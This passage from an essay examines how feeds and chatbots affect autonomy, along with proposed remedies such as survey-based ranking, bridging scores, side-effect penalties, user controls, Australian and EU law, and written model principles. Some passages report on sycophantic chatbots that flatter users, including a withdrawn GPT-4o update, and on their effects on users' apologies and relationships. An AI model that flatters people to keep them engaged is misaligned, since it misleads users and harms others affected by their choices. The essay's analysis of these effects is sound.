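One objection is that people choose to use step counters, feeds and chatbots, and most can stop whenever they like. Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for this. In their study, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to.

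Those people knew how a short conversation felt, but not what weeks of such conversations might do. In a different reply, which Leslie quotes in his newsletter, Nguyen compares value capture to clicking "agree" on a software licence. The user consents, but only to the whole package, and she has no say in how her wristband counts steps. Evidence from social media also shows that some people want limits on their own use, and that many students stay on TikTok only because other students do.

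If someone understands what an app does to her and is glad of it, her consent satisfies Frankfurt's account of autonomy and probably Christman's. Consent does less to establish the autonomy of the participants in the oracle study, who had not realised how often they were asking for verdicts. Raz would also ask whether she had decent alternatives. On Oshana's account, the freedom to leave does little to make a driver or performer autonomous if their whole income depends on one app.

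### Small choices and large ones

Delegation can also increase autonomy. A man who lets an app choose his route can spend the journey thinking about whether to change jobs. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira defends such reliance even when nobody can explain an algorithm's advice. People already follow doctors' instructions without studying medicine. A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns. Ferreira calls this a "division of deliberative labour" and argues that it lets people achieve more than they could alone.

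An essay published by Santa Clara University objects that people who delegate in this way still choose their goals but lose any ability to reach them without AI. This objection is weak on its own, since most people already depend on others to grow their food and repair their boilers. A more serious problem is that Ferreira assumes the process succeeds at what people use it for. A navigation app mostly does, because the driver chooses the destination and the app is scored on getting him there, but a feed scored on engagement may not, because the user never chose engagement as her goal.

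People also delegate important choices, asking chatbots, for example, whether to leave a partner or confront a parent. *Who's in Charge?* found the highest risk in conversations on such subjects. Nobody seems to have measured whether people use the attention they save on routes and shopping for more important decisions.

Raz's account supports this objection when the choices really are trivial. The man in his pit example has plenty of trivial choices but is not autonomous, so giving some up need not reduce a person's autonomy much. Giving them up is also compatible with the competent-reasoning part of Rubel and colleagues' account, provided that people can still tell when the advice is bad. It is not compatible with Oshana's account if people come to need a company's product for things they could once do themselves and have no say in how it works.

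### More to choose from

Recommenders can also show people things they would never have found alone. Ines discovered weightlifting through a feed, and Eisikovits and Feldman accept that a machine can search far more options than a person can.

Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar tested the effect in a field experiment with a large online retailer, published in 2019. When individual customers received recommendations based on what similar customers had bought, they explored a wider range of products. But similar customers discovered the same products, so overall sales became more concentrated on fewer items.

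This objection best fits Raz's account, which requires an adequate range of options, though a hundred more videos about lifting would add little to Ines's range. On Frankfurt's account, more options do not help a person who wishes she did not want the thing she keeps choosing. They also do not give her the power that Oshana's account requires, since the company still decides what to recommend and can change its recommendations overnight.

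### Harm between people

All four objections are about one person's own choices. Smuha (2022) argues in *The human condition in an algorithmized world* that looking only at such choices misses much of the harm. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, Emmanuel Levinas and other twentieth-century Jewish thinkers, she starts from the claim that human beings always live in relation to one another. AI can therefore do harm by changing how people think about and treat each other, even if no single choice seems to be a loss. She compares the possible results to those of totalitarian rule, which also isolated people and weakened their sense of responsibility.

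The comparison goes far beyond the evidence, but the chatbot experiments support her point about where to look. Cheng and colleagues found that when people wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. The friend who gets no apology never used the chatbot or consented to anything, so she bears an externality, like the residents of a street that an app recommends as a short cut. Her loss would not appear in any measure of the user's autonomy, since the user might endorse every word of the letter.

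Ibrahim and colleagues found a smaller effect over three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but spent just as much time with other people. In another experiment, people who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. On a relational account of autonomy, these changes could matter a great deal if they grew, because people develop and test their values partly by talking to others who may disagree. Three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow, and the researchers asked only the chatbot users about their satisfaction, not their friends or families.

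## Ways to make algorithms take account of wider effects

Some people affected by an algorithm cannot change it, such as the friend who gets no apology because a chatbot flattered the person who owed it, or the café owner in the invented example, who has no control over the feed. Other people would have to act for them. Designers can change the score, users can change their settings, lawmakers can put duties on companies, and developers can train a chatbot on written principles. Evidence about these remedies is uneven. Researchers have tested new rankings on thousands of people, but Australia's new law does not take effect until late 2027.

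### Asking users what they value

The most direct way to widen a feed's score is to add people's opinions of what they saw. In 2021 Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, described how the company does this. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their watch time as valued only if they give it four or five. It then trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. This resembles the regret term that moved the bus notice above the angry post in the invented feed.

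In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Its engineers trained a model to predict the answers and ranked the "bad" posts lower in people's feeds. The New York Times reported in November that users saw fewer of these posts but also opened Facebook less often. The company then chose a milder version, which left more of the posts in people's feeds and did not reduce visits. The survey gave Facebook information its algorithm had lacked, but managers still decided how many visits to give up in order to show fewer "bad" posts.

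Surveys also cover only the people who use the product. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what each reader wanted, they removed attacks on the reader's side and left most of the attacks on the other side. A student might also give every TikTok video five stars even though she would prefer that everyone at her university quit the app.

### Approval across political divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. X already uses a version of it for Community Notes, the corrections that users write under misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and a program fits the ratings to a formula that is roughly

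rating = m + u + n + (v × w).

Here m is the average rating, u is how generous the rater is, v is the rater's viewpoint and w is the note's slant. The approval that remains after accounting for these is n, and a note normally needs a high n to appear. The program works out viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

Suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing users rate two notes. The first gets approval from 90% of the left-wing users and 10% of the right-wing users, or 74% overall. The second gets approval from 65% of each group. The first note would win a simple vote. A bridging score gives each side equal weight, so the first note gets 50% and the second wins with 65%.

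The weakness of this method is that it can keep out true corrections because they divide people. Most proposed notes never appear, and even a note with good evidence has little chance if the two sides disagree about basic facts on the subject.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of alternative rankings. Researchers submitted ideas for better feeds to a competition, and judges chose three. The organisers added two simpler ones, which Jigsaw, a Google unit, partly funded. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five rankings to each participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, except in a control group. The sample was 9,386 American adults who used these sites on a computer.

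The table shows the effect of each ranking on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations. The index combined people's feelings towards the two parties with how comfortable they were having friends from the other side.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
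| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No significant change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | No significant change |
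| Add News | Added reports from 95 credible news organisations, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five, polarisation fell by 0.027. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues equate this with two and a half years of the national trend. Measured in standard deviations, the fall is closer to one year of that trend. People felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own.

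The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed significantly. With ten outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false positive in every two such studies, and the result for polarisation was only just significant. But all five rankings changed polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts for a week. News knowledge did not improve measurably, even among the people who got extra news.

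The new rankings did not reduce use of the platforms much. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking was not the best possible one for keeping people on the site. X could apparently have had a slightly less divisive feed and slightly more use, at least on computers.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been upsetting, or that the added posts pushed out ones people cared about.

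Like the earlier feed trials, this one could not show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, including on phones. Stray and colleagues expect that such a change would have larger effects. But writers might learn to imitate whatever the language model scores as compassionate, and Goodhart's law would then apply to the new score too.

### Penalties for side effects

A survey or a bridging score adds particular things to the score. Researchers in AI safety have looked for a more general penalty, one that would discourage a system from disturbing things its designers forgot to mention. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). It compares the situation after the system acts with the situation if it had done nothing, and charges the system for every state of the world that has become harder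 to reach:

penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

R measures how easily the system can reach x, from 0 (never) to 1 (immediately). Here s is the state the system has produced, and b is the state that would have arisen without the system.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room. The short way earns it 10 points but smashes a vase, while the way round earns 8. The room has four possible states, since the vase can be whole or broken and the door open or shut. If the robot does nothing, it can still bring about all four. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two. The penalty is the share of states lost, which is 0.5 if we ignore how long each state takes to reach. Opening the door adds no penalty, because the robot can shut it again. If the designers multiply the penalty by 10, the short way is worth 5 points and the robot goes round. If they multiply it by 2, the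 short way is worth 9, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a related approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method penalizes each action according to how much it changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals it might have been given, compared with doing nothing. The penalty covers increases as well as decreases, partly to discourage the system from gaining power it does not need. In later work, they found that a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce side effects in a fairly complex computer game.

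The main attraction of both penalties is that nobody has to list things like vases in advance. But they are much harder to apply to a feed. If the news app permanently turned its reader into a conspiracy theorist, relative reachability would penalise the app, because it could never restore her earlier beliefs. But it would penalise the feed that interested Ines in weightlifting in the same way if her interest were permanent. The penalties measure how much has changed, and people have to decide which changes are bad. A designer would also need a model of what a reader, or a whole town, would have been like if the app had done nothing.

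### Who decides what the score includes

Stray and colleagues gave people a feed that was probably better for American politics and slightly worse to use. The participants had agreed to take part, but a platform that did the same to everyone would be accused of paternalism, or overriding people's wishes for their own good.

The charge of paternalism is weak when the term added to the algorithm's score protects someone else. Ranking a false accusation against a café owner lower overrides what a reader might click on, but it protects the owner, as a speed limit outside a school protects children. The charge is also weak when the score includes the reader's own later regret, because the standard is her own. It is stronger when the algorithm shows extra news to a reader who doesn't want any. One could defend the extra news as a benefit to other voters, but a government could defend almost any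 propaganda in the same way.

Nokhiz and colleagues' procedure for listing the people an algorithm affects helps to find what an engagement score leaves out, but someone still has to decide how much each interest is worth. Engagement scores already involve such a decision, because someone at the company chose the score and set its weights. A reasonable rule would be to publish each added term and its weight, and to let users switch off the terms that concern only their own good, but not those that protect other people, such as the café owner.

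### Controls in the user's own words

Users can also tell the algorithm what they want. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests and give feedback in ordinary sentences (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). Meta says that a language model interprets what they write and that recommendations can change within the same session. Instagram and TikTok have controls for particular topics, though TikTok's do not remove a topic completely.

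These controls are directly relevant to A3, the premise that algorithms shape people's lives without regard to their own reasons. The man who is trying to give up betting could now write that he has quit and wants no more casino advertisements or betting videos. The feed would then have evidence that distinguishes him from the man who enjoys betting, which their clicks did not provide.

The weakness is that Meta combines such instructions with its existing signals and has not said exactly how. Suppose a feed gives betting videos a score of 0.9 for him and other videos 0.6, and his instruction takes 0.5 off the betting videos. Their score falls to 0.4, below the others. But if the feed still adds 0.05 each time he clicks on one, despite his instruction, five clicks raise the score to 0.65 and return betting videos to the top.

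Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that when a user pauses or removes a topic, that choice should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. Platforms should also let people suspend one inferred interest while keeping the rest, and explain what they will show instead. Researchers could check whether platforms honor these choices by testing whether an excluded topic comes back early. Trattner adds that these measures don't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

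Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets users choose among feeds that other people have built. Anyone can run a program that picks posts by any rule and sends Bluesky a list of them, which the app then displays. A birdwatcher can follow a feed that shows only posts about birds, in chronological order. This weakens the company's control over the score, which matters on Oshana's account of autonomy because users no longer depend on one company's choice. But people who build feeds can also try to maximize engagement, and the café owner is no better off if a reader chooses a feed full of angry accusations.

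### Australia's choice of feed

Australia has adopted a simpler control as national policy. In *My feed, My Way*, their September 2026 announcement, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells promised people control over their social media algorithms. The idea came partly from a campaign by the group Teach Us Consent. Parliament passed the online safety bill to carry out the promise on 25 November. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose either recommendations or a feed of accounts they follow as their default.

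Many platforms already had a following feed, but users often had to select it again on each visit. Most people in the X trial by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the default feed. Saving users' choice of feed, and showing a notice that makes them think about it, could therefore change what many of them see. A supporter quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* calls it a step "toward restoring autonomy".

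Much depends on rules the minister has yet to make. Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reports that platforms must offer the switch and make it easy to find. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) says the new law lets the minister specify which services must offer it and how it works. The government's description also specifies which accounts the posts come from, but not their order. A platform could therefore rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, and an angry post by someone the reader follows would still come first.

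Before the bill passed, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) argued in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* that the whole idea of an off switch is mistaken, though they welcomed the wider duty of care.

1. A platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so it must always have rules for what to include, remove and put first. A chronological feed is one such set of rules.
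2. What matters is therefore what the rules aim at and whose interests they serve.
3. A choice between two feeds that the platform has designed leaves its aims alone and gives users little power.

The first step is clearly right, and the earlier trials support the third, since a chronological feed did not measurably change Facebook users' politics. The argument is weaker against someone who only wants to scroll less, because people given that feed spent less time on the platform.

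Angus and colleagues give YouTube's work with outside experts on teenagers' accounts as an example of a better aim. Some videos, such as make-up tutorials, break no rule but could harm a girl who watches hundreds of them, so YouTube spreads them out. Australia bans under-16s from having social media accounts, so younger teenagers there no longer get this protection. Angus and colleagues rely on YouTube's own description of its work, which explains its methods but doesn't show that teenagers are better off.

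From the industry's side, Johnson and Kertai (2026) make a similar case for keeping recommendations in *Comments to Australia’s Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*. They wrote it for ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. They accept that recommendation raises real problems with radicalisation, but argue that broad restrictions would also destroy its benefits. They prefer more openness, independent research and tools that let users shape their feeds. This is a good objection to a ban, but a weaker one to Australia's switch, which lets anyone who values recommendations keep them.

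### Europe's duties on large platforms

Controls help only the people who use them, so some governments have placed duties on companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, imposes the broadest. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their design endangers, among other things, elections, public debate, fundamental rights, children or people's mental well-being. In effect, this requires companies to look for harms that their algorithms' scores omit. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. Those that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

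Platforms must also explain the main factors in their recommendations, and the largest must offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram stay on the version without profiling once they chose it, because the apps had been switching them back to the profiled feed. European officials have gone further in voluntary guidelines for protecting children, which recommend complete and permanent resets of a child's feed, according to Trattner.

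The European Commission won its quickest result on addictive design against TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards. The Commission opened a case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had promised never to bring the rewards back to the EU. The programme was new and easy to remove. The Commission's case about TikTok's main app, which covered endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the recommender itself, took two years to reach a preliminary finding, in February 2026. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding.

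The main weakness of risk assessments is that companies write their own. A company's staff know the system best, but they have a reason to understate the risks, and the company pays the auditor who checks the assessment.

### Australia's duty of care

Australia's law combines risk assessments with a right to sue. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that online services must "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". They must assess their risks in writing every year. Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) adds that they must draw attention to major design changes that create new harms, such as endless scrolling. The duty also covers games and chatbots, and chatbots may not build emotional intimacy with children. Low-risk websites, such as a café's, are exempt.

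The largest penalty for a breach is A$109.2 million or, for companies with worldwide turnover above A$2.184 billion, 5% of that turnover. For Meta, 5% of its 2025 revenue would be about US$10 billion, though a court would decide the actual penalty.

The government originally proposed only the fixed amount. It added the percentage and the right to sue in return for the Greens' votes, which it needed in the Senate, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026). Two academics quoted in So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) think the right to sue matters more than it may seem. The original bill aimed to prevent harm but gave injured people no way to seek compensation themselves, and very large companies can treat a regulator's fine as a cost of business.

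The duty may miss most of the social harms attributed to narrow algorithms. A University of Technology Sydney analysis of the September draft (UTS 2026) concluded that it treated safety mainly as a matter of harmful content and conduct, and that in practice it was unlikely to cover risks to democracy, elections or a free press, which the European law names. A feed that made a whole country slightly more hostile, without seriously harming any one user, might satisfy the duty.

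Opponents fear the law covers too much. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) quotes the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, who called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The American ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, also notes the risk to free expression.

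That fear has the same structure as the argument against narrow scores. Suppose a post earns a platform $1 but has a 10% chance of being harmful, which would bring a $20 penalty. The expected penalty is $2, so the platform removes the post, even though nine in ten such posts are harmless. The loss to the writers and readers of those nine posts is an externality of the fine. A duty covering the design of the whole system should create less pressure to remove harmless posts than a fine for each harmful one. Regulators could reduce that pressure further by also counting the lawful posts a platform wrongly removes.

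### Making companies pay for outside costs

Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the cost that an activity imposes on other people, an idea that goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1920. The Braess example shows how to calculate one. The average journey is shortest when 500 of the 4,000 drivers use the new link, but without a charge all 4,000 use it.

1. With 500 drivers on the link, each narrow road carries 2,250 cars. One more car delays each of them by 0.6 seconds, or 22.5 minutes in total.
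2. A driver who moves to the link from an old route uses one more narrow road than before. The right toll is therefore worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time.
3. A driver on the link then spends 45 minutes and pays the equivalent of 22.5. That equals the 67.5 minutes that everyone else spends, so nobody gains by switching.

Drivers are better off than without the link only if the council gives the money back. Shared equally, it is worth about 2.8 minutes each, which brings the average down from 67.5 minutes to 64.7, just below the original 65. Real charges can work too. Traffic into and out of central Stockholm fell by about a fifth after the city tried a congestion charge in 2006, which it soon made permanent.

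Nobody can yet calculate such a toll for a feed, because there is no agreed monetary value for the harm an angry post does to people who never see it. Proposals therefore tax something easier to measure. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have suggested a 50% tax on large companies' revenue from digital advertising, which would make subscriptions more attractive by comparison. But the tax would be the same on an advertisement beside the bus notice as on one beside the accusation against the café, so companies would have a reason to sell less advertising but no particular reason to make the feeds that carry it less harmful.

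Liability lets a court consider the harm itself, as juries did in the 2026 trials over addictive design, so a company pays more if it does more damage. But someone has to prove that the product injured them, and the injury has to be serious enough to make a lawsuit worth the trouble. Few residents would sue a navigation app for sending six more cars down their street, even if it did the same to many other streets.

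### Written principles for general models

A chatbot that answers questions about leases, arguments and grief affects people in too many ways for its designers to list. Some developers therefore write down principles and train the model to apply them. Anthropic, for example, published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers, so the principles become part of what the model is trained to optimize.

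Parts of Claude's constitution address effects that narrow scores leave out. It asks Claude to consider harm to people outside the conversation, and not to encourage reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection. Relying on Claude for code, for example, is acceptable if the user is happy never to learn programming. This standard is close to Frankfurt's and Christman's tests of autonomy. The constitution also notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

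OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, whose October 2026 version lists human agency among its values. Even someone who bets that she will break her own resolution has agency in the philosophers' minimal sense, so what this value means in practice depends on how OpenAI interprets it in training.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may behave differently. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 already included a rule against sycophancy. Two months later, the company released a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw because the model flattered users.

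*Who's in Charge?* measured what Claude did in real conversations from December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so the results can serve as a baseline. If researchers applied the same ratings to later models and found that users handed over their judgment in a smaller share of conversations, that would be some evidence that the constitution's principles worked. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers did not work for Anthropic and if they allowed for changes in what people ask.

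Better measurement would not resolve a conflict within the principles. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and says she only wants a yes or a no. Respecting her agency could mean giving her the answer she asked for or helping her decide for herself. In the oracle study, people who asked for verdicts often wished afterwards that they had done so less, which favours helping her decide. But a chatbot that always declined to give a verdict would annoy someone who had already thought about the question for a year, and it may be unable to tell from one conversation whether she is such a person.
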